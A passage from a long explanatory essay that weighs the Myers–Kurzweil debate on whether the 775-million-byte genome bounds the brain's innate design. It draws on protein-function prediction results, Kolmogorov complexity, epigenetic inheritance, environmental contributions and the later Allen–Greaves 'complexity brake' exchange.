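Novella added that sequencing was an unusually favourable example, because the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, whereas each step in understanding the brain may be harder than the one before. His own example was speech recognition, a field in which Kurzweil had made his name, and where accuracy had been improving ever more slowly. Neural networks have since improved speech recognition enormously, so it no longer illustrates the point well. But a problem can still get harder as fast as the tools get better, and Kurzweil gave no reason to think that understanding the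 brain would be an exception.

These objections weaken the forecast of 2029 but don't affect the genome argument, because the brain's innate design would be the same length even if nobody understood the brain until 2130.

### What a protein's sequence reveals

Myers's most detailed examples concern proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines which other molecules it can act on. In his first post, Myers picked two proteins that play a role in the brain and asked what anyone could learn about them from their sequences.

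One was RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids. It acts on MTOR, a protein that helps a cell match its growth to its food supply. MTOR works in two different groups of proteins, and RHEB activates it in one and inhibits it in the other. Overall, this regulates how much cells multiply. The other example was FABP7, which has 132 amino acids. Experiments on mice showed that certain cells in the developing brain make FABP7 only if another protein can attach to a particular switch beside its gene, and that the forebrain makes much less of it if the mouse lacks two receptors from the Notch family. Biologists discovered all this by interfering with one molecule and measuring what happened to others, because they could not have calculated it from the two sequences.

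Myers also mocked Kurzweil for supposedly reducing RHEB to 12 bytes and FABP7 to 8. He didn't show his working, but you get his numbers if you allow a byte for each amino acid and divide by 16, the ratio of Kurzweil's 800 million bytes to his 50 million. Applying that ratio to a single gene is unfair to Kurzweil, because it was supposed to come from repeats across the whole genome, and an ordinary gene contains few of them. At 4.4 bits per amino acid, RHEB takes about 100 bytes. Myers could have accepted the larger number without weakening his point, because those 100 bytes don't describe what RHEB does either.

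In 2010 this was a decisive objection to a plan to compute a brain from DNA. Such a program would have to work out how some 20,000 kinds of protein fold and affect one another, then follow them through what Myers put at a few hundred billion cells, each responding to its neighbours. Kurzweil replied that he had no such plan, and did not address the two proteins.

He could have said more, because the examples don't count against his estimate of size. RHEB's partners are proteins too, and their sequences are also in the genome. Complicated interactions between these proteins make the genome much harder to understand and simulate, but don't make it longer. In a living cell, RHEB reaches MTOR and acts on it by ordinary chemistry, whether or not any biologist can explain how.

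### The protein predictions, checked

Myers pointed out in 2010 that nobody had solved protein folding, the problem of calculating a protein's shape from its sequence. He called solving it an essential first step for the plan he attributed to Kurzweil. Ten years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, largely solved it for single proteins with AlphaFold. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) describes this as the biggest breakthrough AI had yet made in science. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted structures, and their accuracy regularly rivals that of experiments. Newer systems also handle groups of molecules that fit together, including ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released in May.

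Myers also predicted that in 2020 people would still be unable to give a computer the sequence of an unknown protein and get back a complete description of all its functions. He was right, and this is still not possible in 2026.

Biologists measure progress on this problem with a competition called the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA). *LAFA*, a paper on comparing such methods, explains that research groups submit predictions for a large set of proteins, and the organisers score the predictions once laboratory results come in. Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026), in *On the state of protein function prediction*, report on the fourth round, which tested 148 methods on 46,205 proteins using results gathered over five years. The methods were clearly better than those of earlier rounds, but they did less well on proteins with some known functions that turned out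 to have others. This matters because Myers asked for all of a protein's functions. De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, found further improvement in the fifth round and attributed part of it to predicted structures, so solving folding helped with predicting function but was not enough to solve it.

Progress is slowest on the kind of function in Myers's examples. Biologists distinguish a protein's molecular function, such as cutting another protein in two, from the biological process it contributes to, such as the growth of the brain. A new prediction method in *Beyond Static Structures* (2026) scored 0.48 for molecular function and only 0.32 for biological process, where 1 is perfect. Both scores were the highest among the methods compared. Myers's description of RHEB was mostly about process, since it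 concerned how the protein helps to control growth. Prediction methods also have little data to learn from, because experiments have established functions for only about 1% of the proteins in the main database, according to *ProtFun*, a paper on another prediction method.

General-purpose AI models have begun to read protein sequences too. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, tested several of them in November without giving them any tools. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon all correctly classified 20 working enzymes of one family as active. They classified none as active after the researchers changed a single crucial amino acid in each, a difference that takes close reading of the sequence to detect. But when asked what 12 proteins with newly released structures do, Fable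 5.2 got five right, Opus 5.5 four and Neon two. Their wrong answers were worded as confidently as their correct ones.

Twelve proteins is a small sample, and Mungall and Joachimiak did not compare the models with specialised programs. One of their cases suggests that even better models may not be able to tell whether a protein is active from its sequence alone. A worm protein called kin-32 has all the usual features of an active enzyme, and all three models classified it as active, but an earlier laboratory test had found no activity. The protein might still work inside the worm, where something else may switch it on, and only an experiment can settle whether it does.

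Even very simple organisms have proteins that nobody can explain. Engineers built the bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 to have as few genes as possible, and it has fewer than 500. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* nevertheless lists some of the bacterium's proteins as needing further experiments, and mentions tasks that the cell probably performs although nobody has found the genes responsible. Myers's fallback prediction, that nobody would complete an experimental catalogue of everything the brain's proteins do, has also held up.

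A program that could describe every function of any protein would remove a large obstacle to simulating a brain from DNA, but the genome would still be 775 million bytes long. The lack of such a program also doesn't show that anything is missing from the genome. Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unravelled an enzyme in a test tube and found that it could fold itself back into working order. Its sequence was enough to determine its shape, though computers couldn't reliably predict a protein's shape from its sequence until some sixty years later.

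### Tools, data and seeds

Myers's other arguments address the claim that Kurzweil did make, that the genome limits how much innate design a brain can have. One is that the genome contains no design, only "molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic" that make cells respond to their surroundings. Kurzweil conceded in his letter that the information in the genome goes through a complex process to produce a brain, but maintained that this information still limits how much the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment.

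Kurzweil has the stronger argument if the question is only whether the genome contains a picture of the brain. Most computer programs consist of tools and conditional logic, and a program doesn't have to resemble its output. Kurzweil had also been saying for years that the genome describes a process. Myers's reference to the cells' surroundings is a more serious objection, because Kurzweil's total leaves out any information that comes from them.

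Myers then restated his objection for computer scientists, writing that the genome is the data and the program is the organism's development, which uses that data. Kurzweil did not answer this point separately in his letter. Calling the genome data does not make it longer, since a computer also stores its programs as data. But the remark raises the question of how much the machine contributes, which several people in the MetaFilter discussion put more clearly than Myers did. One joked that the code might be only a million lines but that the machine to run it would be the hard part. Another pointed out that a program for a complicated processor can be short because the processor does so much itself, and that the same program may be far longer on a simpler one. A living cell is a very complicated processor, so anyone who wants to run Kurzweil's million lines on an ordinary computer has to add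 whatever the cell contributes that isn't already in its DNA.

In his second post, Myers made the objection more general. He described the genome as a seed of information that starts a process, after which many activities and interactions add more information. He argued that measuring the seed therefore puts no upper limit on the complexity of the process. As an example, he said nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games need very little information. An exact copy of the processor also wouldn't include the game *Halo: Reach*, which has to be supplied separately.

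Whether Myers is right depends on what the activities are. If K stands for description length, the rule is roughly this:

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(other inputs) + K(machine)

The other inputs are everything outside the genome that affects the brain, such as a chemical in the womb or ten years of school. Steps that follow from the genome and the inputs already counted add nothing to the right-hand side, however many there are. The five-state Busy Beaver machine runs for 47 million steps, and 44 bits still describe everything it leaves on its tape. Similarly, two cells that exchange signals add nothing to the total if their genes and chemistry determine what they send and how they react. An interaction adds description length only when it brings in something new from outside, or when chance decides an outcome that matters.

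Myers treats both sorts of interaction as adding information, but his example contains only one of them. Programmers wrote *Halo*, and someone has to load it onto the processor, so the example shows that a small genome doesn't limit what an adult can know. Kurzweil accepted that. Even in the *Wired* report, he says that a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it. His claim was about the newborn brain, which corresponds to the processor without the software. The number of transistors in a processor doesn't limit the software, but the length of a full description of the processor does limit how complicated the processor itself can be.

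### Repeated modules and unique neurons

Kurzweil's letter also gave a second line of evidence, which doesn't depend on DNA. He argued that the brain itself repeats the same structures many times. He again described the cerebellum as one module copied ten billion times. In his view, the cortex, the folded outer layer that people use for abstract thought, has a more complicated module for recognising patterns, copied about a billion times. He admitted that the connections between modules also contain information, but thought that they too were massively repetitive.

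Myers agreed that the cortex consists of layers with similar elements repeated in broad arrays, but he thought the differences between those elements matter. His example was the pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex. A trained observer can recognise one instantly, yet each is "as unique as a snowflake", with its own branches and connections. Myers thought that a cortex made of identical neurons would not work, and would certainly not be a copy of Kurzweil's own brain.

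Novella made a similar objection about the modules. He accepted that patterns recur billions of times, but each copy also has its own meaningful connections to other parts of the brain and to the body, so "repeat a billion times" leaves out much of the description. He allowed that Kurzweil might have a point about the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid matching the field of view. But that is the easiest case, and the regions for language or planning have no such simple map. Nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents a single word, or even how hard it would be to find out.

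These are good objections to Kurzweil's second line of evidence. Repetition suggests that a short description exists, but no one can put a limit on its length until someone has written down the module, the rule for connecting the copies, and the exceptions that matter. Kurzweil had not done this for the cortex. Researchers have since examined repeated circuits in far more detail.

The same objections are much weaker against the limit set by the genome. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections or the differences between the modules. Even one yes-or-no choice for each of Kurzweil's ten billion modules in the cerebellum would take 1.25 billion bytes, so the differences have to come from general rules, from chance, or from outside.

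Myers wrote that the genome doesn't specify the differences between pyramidal neurons. These differences undermine Kurzweil's limit only if a normal newborn brain needs particular ones and gets them from somewhere other than the genome. Random differences that are interchangeable are not part of the design, and differences that come from experience are learned content.

Novella thought something like this is true. He objected to Kurzweil's phrase about the brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment, because no such brain exists in development. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and depth perception needs input from both eyes. Parts of the brain that control movement develop through use against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. Without such input, a brain would develop abnormally.

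This is the strongest objection in the exchange, but its force depends on how much the input has to contain. Emlen's buntings needed only a sky that turned, even around the wrong star. If the visual cortex needs only light and moving edges, almost any surroundings will provide them, and a programmer could describe them briefly. If it needs particular patterns that only certain surroundings supply, the description has to include them, and Kurzweil's total is too small. Novella wrote that Kurzweil underestimated how much information development adds, but neither of them gave a number for it, and nor did Myers.

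## Since 2010: do cells, the womb and experience add to the design?

Kurzweil's byte counts include only DNA. If an egg cell or a womb supplied several billion bytes of design, as Myers's comparison of the genome to a seed would allow, the 775 million bytes of DNA would do little to limit the total amount of design in a brain. Some of these contributions can now be roughly estimated.

### What a ten-line program leaves out

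A task that takes a short program on one computer may take an enormous one on another. The following Python program reads a letter in HTML, the markup language of web pages, and saves it both as a picture and as a printable document:

```python
from playwright.sync_api import sync_playwright
text = open("letter.html").read()
with sync_playwright() as p:
    browser = p.chromium.launch()
    page = browser.new_page()
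    page.set_content(text)
    page.screenshot(path="letter.png")
    page.pdf(path="letter.pdf")
    browser.close()
print("done")
```

The program takes up about 300 bytes and relies on other code for nearly everything it does. It calls a library, a collection of ready-made code, which starts the web browser Chromium. Chromium takes up more than 100 million bytes, and it draws the letters, breaks the lines and lays out the page. On a computer without a browser, a programmer would have to supply one, which would make the description several hundred thousand times as long.

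Kolmogorov proved that such differences between machines have a limit. *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox* gives the result, which for any object x and any two general-purpose machines A and B is

|K<sub>A</sub>(x) − K<sub>B</sub>(x)| ≤ C

Here K<sub>A</sub>(x) is the description length of x on machine A. The additive constant C is roughly the length of a program that makes one machine behave like the other, so it depends on the two machines but not on x. In the example, C is about the size of the browser. Once the programmer has installed the browser, short programs can print any number of letters.

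Mathematicians can usually ignore C because they study ever longer objects, and any fixed number eventually becomes negligible beside them. But the genome argument concerns a single object, the brain, and moves from a living cell to a very different machine, a computer. If C were ten billion bytes, the size of the genome would be almost no guide to the size of the program.

C might also be small. Computers are better than cells at some things, such as multiplying large numbers, and there is no obvious reason intelligence should be easier to specify in DNA than in code. This is only a reason not to expect a large difference in one direction, and it doesn't give a figure for C.

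The conditional description length K(x | y) is the size of the shortest program that produces x on a machine that already has y. The ten-line program is short *given the browser*. For an egg cell or a womb, the relevant measure is how much information it adds to the genome, because Kurzweil's total already includes anything that follows from the genome.

### An egg comes ready-made

No genome has ever built a cell from nothing. A fertilised egg already contains membranes, proteins and RNA from the mother, and ribosomes, the structures that assemble new proteins. In *Alternative framework for heredity proposed*, the biologist Antony Jose calls DNA at best a scrambled list of ingredients and says the information for life is in the whole egg. *A “poly-matter network” conception of biological inheritance* makes a similar point using cooking as an analogy. A recipe alone doesn't explain a roast,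 because the result also depends on the ingredients and utensils.

The egg even supplies the table for reading genes, which matches each group of three bases to an amino acid or a stop signal. A programmer who had only the DNA sequence would also need this table, but it takes up only about 35 bytes.

In an online discussion in 2025, a reader suggested to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's algorithms, that machinery in the cell and the womb might construct parts of the brain's algorithm. Byrnes replied that the genome also provides the design of this machinery, so the limit still holds. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, make the same point about the egg. They compare the genome to a compressed file and the cell to the decoder that unpacks it, but they note that the previous generation's DNA directed the making of the egg's proteins.

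This reply is nearly right, but the mother's cells also came from an egg, and so on back to the first cells, so DNA has never done the job alone. There is a similar loop in programming. Programmers often write a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, in the same language that it translates. The source code is then useless without an older, working copy of the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can pass a hidden feature on to every later version of itself, even though the feature appears nowhere in the source code.

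Cells can also pass on changes in their structure. *Paramecium* is a single-celled pond organism covered in rows of beating hairs. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn reported that when a row faced the wrong way, the cell's descendants inherited the reversed row for hundreds of generations, with no change in their genes. New parts of the row line up with the old ones.

In vertebrates, too, the egg can affect the body plan. Yonghua Sun and colleagues put carp nuclei into goldfish eggs whose own nuclei had been removed, and reported in 2005 that the cloned fish had about as many vertebrae as a goldfish. The carp's DNA evidently did not determine the number by itself. But goldfish DNA had directed the making of the egg, so the rest of the information probably came from the goldfish genome. In ordinary reproduction, the mother's genome and the child's are nearly identical, so counting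 both would count the same design twice.

The machinery of a cell also changes to match its DNA. In 2007 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute moved the genome of one species of bacterium into cells of another. The cells that grew from them had the proteins of the donor species. The old machinery was needed to get the new genome started, but later generations of cells built their machinery from the donor's genes.

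Much of this machinery is far older than brains. When Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues replaced 414 essential yeast genes, one at a time, with their human counterparts, nearly half of the replacements worked. Humans and yeast last shared an ancestor about a billion years ago, so whatever they still have in common did not evolve to build brains. Similarly, a browser contains nothing about any particular letter, but a programmer would struggle without one.

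Denis Noble, an Oxford physiologist, would put the egg's contribution much higher. In Noble (2026), *Review of: “Do We Understand Heredity and Evolution? No”*, he compares the DNA with a digitised image of the rest of the egg cell and finds more information in the image. But the size of an image depends on its resolution, so a better microscope would produce a larger file of the same egg. The file would also record the position of every small structure, even though another egg with those structures in slightly different places would develop just as well.

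Nobody has measured what remains after subtracting everything that follows from the genome. Mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, have their own DNA, but it is only 16,569 base pairs long, or about 4,000 bytes. Each known case of self-copying structure, such as the reversed hairs, involves only a few alternatives. Any DNA sequence can be copied, which makes DNA a much better place for natural selection to accumulate a large design.

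### Marks on the DNA

Cells also attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, mostly where a C comes just before a G. These epigenetic marks help determine which genes are active. If parents pass the marks on to their children, the marks are a second channel of inheritance that Kurzweil left out.

*Identification of intergenerational epigenetic inheritance by whole genome DNA methylation analysis* reports a search for inherited methylation marks in four families, each with two parents and one child. The researchers found 1.5 million sites where the parents in at least one family differed in methylation by more than 20% and the pattern was compatible with ordinary inheritance. At all but 3,488 of these sites, the marks correlated with a DNA variant, so they may have followed from the sequence. The remaining 3,488 sites hold 436 bytes at one bit per site.

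That figure is probably too low, because with only twelve people and millions of DNA variants, many variants will match a given pattern of marks by chance. But even if none of the 1.5 million sites depended on DNA, they would hold less than 190,000 bytes.

The study looked for differences between people, so it could not count marks that everyone shares. The human genome has roughly 28 million places for a methyl group of this kind, so one bit for each gives an upper limit of 3.5 million bytes, about a twentieth of the lowest estimate of functional DNA. Even this overstates what the marks add, because an embryo removes most of them within days of fertilisation and then lays down new ones, using enzymes whose genes are already counted. Other epigenetic marks, on the proteins around which DNA winds, are harder to count.

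*The social construction of the social epigenome and the larger biological context* gives another reason to doubt that the marks hold much design. A methyl group is the same wherever it is, so it cannot alone account for the distinctive features of a species. Sites differ mainly in the DNA around them.

### Physics does the folding

Genes specify the order of amino acids in a protein, and physical forces fold the chain. Mitchell and Cheney point out that a genome doesn't have to encode the forces that stick cells together or the tension in their membranes either, because these arise from physics in any embryo.

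Cells, the womb and experience add very little to the description of a brain, because the laws that govern atoms and electrons in a cell fit on a page and also apply to rocks and livers. The design of a brain is unlikely to be hidden in the endless digits of the constants of physics, because those constants were the same before there were any brains, and they are the same for octopuses and parrots, whose brains are very different. Neurons also work despite the continual jostling of their molecules, so it is hard to see how they could depend on a constant's billionth digit.

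Physical processes can produce patterns without a plan. In 1952 Alan Turing showed mathematically that two chemicals that react with each other and spread at different speeds can form spots or stripes. *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* concludes, however, that modern versions of Turing's models do not by themselves explain how embryos reliably develop the right form. Models based on gene networks have better explained how cells acquire their types, though they tend to neglect the mechanics of tissue. Physics seems to make a range of patterns possible, and genes help select among them.

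The difficulty in simulating physics on a computer is running time. In 2010 Anton, a supercomputer built for simulating molecules, needed months to simulate a thousandth of a second of one small protein's motion. A brain takes years to develop and contains an enormous number of proteins.

Faster methods exist, but they make the program longer. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version of DeepMind's protein-folding program, uses about 93 million numbers that it learned from known protein structures. At four bytes each, they take up about 370 million bytes, almost half the size of the uncompressed genome. The program needs far less computing because it stores results that one could in principle derive from a page of physics equations.

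The same trade-off applies to the brain. A program that simulated every atom could be short but would never finish in practice. To run at a useful speed, a program must describe directly what neurons do as a result of their chemistry. That might take a few equations for each type of neuron or a great many special rules, and the size of the genome doesn't show which.

### Random choices

Mitchell and Cheney explain the role of chance in development with a picture that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. It shows a cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. Genes shape the landscape, but where the ground is nearly flat, a small disturbance can send the ball either way. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, adds that gene activity fluctuates at random, which makes the brain's wiring impossible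 to predict from the genome alone. These accidents add to the description of one person's brain, but they don't add to its design if different accidents would have worked equally well.

In a well-studied example, fruit fly cells can cut and join the copies of a gene called *Dscam1* in 38,016 ways, each producing a slightly different surface protein. Each neuron produces a small, largely random set of these proteins. Branches with matching proteins repel each other, so a neuron's branches spread out instead of clumping, but they can still cross the branches of a neighbour with different proteins.

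Recording one choice among 38,016 takes about 15 bits. If each of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain made only one such choice, a list of the choices would fill about 270,000 bytes. Nothing in that list is design, because almost any protein will do for a given neuron if its neighbours have different ones. The genome needs only the instructions for the proteins and a way of choosing among them at random. A programmer could get the same effect with a pseudorandom number generator, a few lines of code whose output looks random.

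More generally, chance can't supply much of the design, because a process that produces a feature only occasionally isn't good enough if every normal brain needs that feature. *The social construction of the social epigenome* stresses that cells have regulatory mechanisms that buffer random events and keep the outcome of development constant. Random variation survives mainly where it does no harm, or where, as in the fly, any random choice will do.

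### What genes leave to the surroundings

The environment is harder to dismiss, because it is reliable as well as informative. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, describe a process they call developmental compression. Suppose a step in development needs a signal that the organism's genes produce. If the environment always provides the same signal, the organism can lose the instructions for making it, which shortens the genome without changing the result.

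Vitamin C is a simple case. Most mammals make their own, but the ancestors of monkeys and apes lost the working gene for the last enzyme in the process, probably because their diet contained plenty of the vitamin. The enzyme has about 440 amino acids in rats, so its sequence amounts to about 240 bytes. Without the enzyme, people now depend on plants for the vitamin.

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued since the late 1980s that the same thing happens with the mind. A genome doesn't have to describe everything about space, time and causality for a child to develop an intuitive grasp of physics, because every child handles objects that obey the same laws. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* argues more generally that how much information a DNA sequence contains depends on the environment in which an organism uses it.

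The womb is the first such environment, and it seems to contribute little to the design. Children born to surrogate mothers who are not genetically related to them have normal brains, so almost any healthy woman's womb can supply what a developing brain needs from it. The human genome also contains the design of the womb, so most of the womb's contribution is already in the count.

### Hallquist's criticism of Yudkowsky

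The role of the environment became an issue again after a debate in June 2011 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that the brain is not very complicated compared with software like Windows Vista. He said that at least 90% of the 750 megabytes of human DNA is junk, and that the rest has to specify the entire body with only about 30,000 genes. He added that the cortex has just 52 major areas on each side. He found it surprising that something so simple could be so powerful, and guessed that it involves about a thousand deep mathematical insights into intelligence.

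Chris Hallquist (2012), in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, objected to each part of this. The number of large brain areas doesn't show how complex the wiring inside them is. A small genome doesn't imply a simple brain, because the brain may also be built with information from outside. And a small, powerful system need not contain deep insights. If Microsoft told its programmers to make Windows as compressible as possible, they would find ways to reuse code for several jobs, but they might learn nothing about building better operating systems. Similarly, cells can often make more than one protein from the same gene.

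The last of these objections is weaker than it looks. A reader replied that reusing code does tend to make software more capable, and mentioned a project that aimed to do the work of Windows, Office and a web browser in about 20,000 lines. Still, Hallquist was right that a design's size alone can't show how many insights it contains, or whether they are about intelligence.

Hallquist illustrated the objection about outside information with ocular dominance columns, which are bands in the visual cortex where neurons respond mainly to one eye or the other. He wrote that they fail to form in animals raised in darkness, but that isn't true in general. Jonathan Horton and Davina Hocking found in 1996 that newborn monkeys with no visual experience already had columns much like those of adults. Experience does alter the columns afterwards. If one eye stays shut during early life, its bands shrink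 and the other eye's bands expand.

Signals that the retina itself produces may partly explain such early order. Before a young mammal can see, waves of activity sweep across its retinas, so neighbouring cells tend to fire at about the same time. Fibres that fire together tend to strengthen their connections to the same targets, which helps the brain arrange them into a map of the retina. In mice with abnormal waves, the map is less precise. Here the brain learns from data that its own cells generate, so the environment has added nothing.

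Later development does need real images. Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper (1970) raised kittens in drums painted with vertical or horizontal stripes, and found that hardly any neurons in the visual cortex responded to lines in the direction the kittens had not seen. Later experiments found weaker effects. Even the original result means only that a kitten must see edges in different directions, so the visual experience Novella thought essential doesn't have to contain much specific information.

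Language requires more, because a child has to hear or see it from other people, though they may not have to supply a complete language. When new schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together from the late 1970s, the children developed a sign language that no adult had taught them, and younger pupils made it more elaborate.

Several readers thought that Hallquist's objection missed the purpose of the argument. One pointed out in the discussion of *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* that a newborn has received little information from outside but can already learn. Another asked how much code a system would need to grow up to human-level thinking, given a child's opportunities to see and act. The information a child gets from the world doesn't undermine the argument when it is used to answer that question, because the system would get that information too.

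Part of the disagreement was about the word "innate". Hallquist used it for any feature that develops in the overwhelming majority of conditions in which a species actually lives. A reader noted that this would include features that depend on complicated things all those conditions share. If every human community has a language with certain properties, those properties are innate by Hallquist's definition, even if every child learns them. The genome can limit innate design in Kurzweil's narrower sense, but not in Hallquist's.

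### The world as a standard library

A contributor to the forum LessWrong has taken this further by comparing the environment to a standard library, the large collection of ready-made code that comes with a programming language. On this view, evolution only has to find a short way of turning the information in the world into an adult brain.

For example, evolution could ensure that children recognise bears without storing a description of a bear in DNA. Parents would only need to show their children pictures of bears. Every child would then learn the concept, and it would look as built-in as the fear of heights. Very short instructions in the genome, such as "copy this circuit to another region" or "combine half of it with that one", could also have elaborate results if they applied to circuits the brain had already learned.

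This is a good reason not to infer a simple adult mind from a small genome, but a much weaker objection to a limit on the design itself. An instruction to copy a learned circuit takes up space in the genome, and so does whatever identifies the right circuit, so the genome's size limits the number of such instructions. The world also differs from a real standard library, which programmers write to be useful to other programmers. Light and gravity were not designed to help brains develop, so evolution can use only the regularities that happen to exist.

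Parents and teachers are an exception, because their behaviour evolved, partly through genes and partly through culture, to help children grow up. The count already includes the genetic part, which is in the human genome, but not the cultural part. A person who grew up without the cultural part would lack much of what makes an adult capable.

*A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) roughly estimates that nature and nurture each need to provide only gigabytes of information, far less than a bare list of the brain's connections would take. If so, a lifetime of experience contributes at least as much to an adult brain as the genome does, and nothing about the genome limits how much experience could contribute.

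### Whether DNA deserves a special place

Supporters of developmental systems theory would reject this way of dividing things up. The theory, associated especially with Susan Oyama and Paul Griffiths, treats an organism as the product of many resources that it inherits together, including the cell, the environment and sometimes a culture. According to Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for in Philosophy of Biology?*, the theory mainly claims that many causes act together in development, that none is sufficient alone, and that no fundamental difference separates the genetic causes from the others. Its supporters do not claim that all causes are equally important in every case.

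According to *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, Griffiths and Russell Gray saw two acceptable ways of using the word "information". Biologists can apply it to every resource in development, or they can pick one resource for convenience and treat the others as background conditions, like the quality of a telephone line. Griffiths and Gray saw no principled reason to pick DNA. But the biologists who did pick it, such as Ernst Mayr and John Maynard Smith, were more interested in evolution than in development, and they chose DNA because it passes almost unchanged from one generation to the next.

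Critics of the theory have looked for an objective difference between DNA and other causes. The philosopher Kenneth Waters compares DNA with RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. Different changes to a gene lead to many different RNA molecules, but changes to the enzyme mostly slow or stop the copying. James Woodward compares this to a radio, where the dial determines which station plays and the on/off switch determines whether anything plays.

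Griffiths and other colleagues turned the comparison into a measurement:

I = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H(E) is the uncertainty about an effect, in bits, and H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty that remains after someone sets the cause to a known value. If a dial selects one of 16 equally likely stations, setting it removes four bits of uncertainty, while setting an on/off switch removes at most one. Measured by the bits removed, the proteins that control how cells cut and join RNA can have an influence on the final RNA sequence comparable to DNA's. Marcel Weber used the same measure and found that DNA scores higher.

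None of this settles how far the genome limits the design. The measurement concerns causes that vary, and a large machine may never vary. In the ten-line program, the browser has no influence on what the letter says, but anyone who wants to print the letter needs the whole browser. Similarly, even if DNA were the only cause that scored highly, a cell could still be hard to replace.

Developmental systems theory could also be right about causes and the limit could still hold. Even if the egg, its marks and the womb are causes of the same basic kind as DNA, they may contribute far fewer bytes of information that don't follow from a genome. To overturn the limit, a supporter of the theory would have to find a lot of such information, and the theory in its present form doesn't help with the search. Mitchell and Cheney, who sympathize with some of its aims, complain that it remains vague.

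### The limit that survives

The version of the limit that these arguments leave standing is conditional:

K(innate design | cell, physics, normal environment) ≤ K(genome) + a remainder

The remainder covers inherited marks and structures that do not follow from anybody's DNA. The estimate for methyl groups suggests that they add a few million bytes at most. There is no total for the self-copying structures, but the known examples are small. If selection has preserved between 64 and 115 million bytes of DNA, this remainder would add little. A human egg needs no large body of instructions besides DNA to grow a brain that can learn, provided it has a healthy womb and then ordinary surroundings.

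The items before the inequality sign are conditions because leaving them out would change the answer, some more than others. A programmer doesn't have to write a description of the world, since a machine can have a camera, a microphone and people to talk to. Physics is short to describe but too slow to simulate in full. In place of the cell, a program needs some replacement for whatever neurons compute through their chemistry, and that replacement could be much shorter or much longer than the genome.

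## 2011 to 2019: from counting megabytes to arguing for simple learning algorithms

The idea of having a machine learn what would take too long to program is older than the genome argument. Turing (1950) thought that a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so at that rate sixty programmers could finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. He also compared the structure of this child machine to hereditary material, three years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He left open whether the machine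 should start as simple as possible or with a complete system of logic built in.

Turing could only hope that the mechanism was small, but Kurzweil's byte counts gave a reason to think so. After 2011, people increasingly used these counts to argue about what kind of program the brain runs, as well as how long that program is.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an essay in *Technology Review* against Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. As AI Impacts summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, fast hardware is not enough, and the software could come only from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves doubted that the scientific understanding would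 arrive in time.

Their reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Allen and Greaves wrote that a computer contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and environmental factors have individually refined every structure and circuit in the brain, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more". The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes this passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thinks the same is true of cancer and of macroeconomics.

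Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed. Kurzweil answered Allen's complexity brake by pointing to the limited information in the genome. In extracts quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that mostly sided with Allen, he argued that a brain in which every circuit was unique would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information. The genome holds far less, and he thought epigenetic information added little.

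This rules out one reading of what Allen and Greaves wrote, that evolution shaped each of the brain's connections separately, because the genome is too small to list them all. But they had also mentioned environmental factors, which the genome doesn't limit, and their argument didn't depend on every connection being special. The genome could easily specify a brain with a few thousand kinds of circuit, each with its own rules, and each kind might still take a laboratory years to understand. The complexity brake is about how hard a description is to find, and even a short one can be very hard to find, as the decades of work on the five-state Busy Beaver showed.

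Kurzweil came closer to answering this in his next book, *How to Create a Mind* (2012), where he compared the brain to a pancreas. Engineers who build an artificial pancreas work out how one islet cell controls insulin and apply that to a large group of cells, without simulating every part of each cell. The comparison works because doctors know what a pancreas is for. Allen and Greaves had made the opposite point about birds, arguing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts function together. Nobody could say what function most circuits in the cortex performed.

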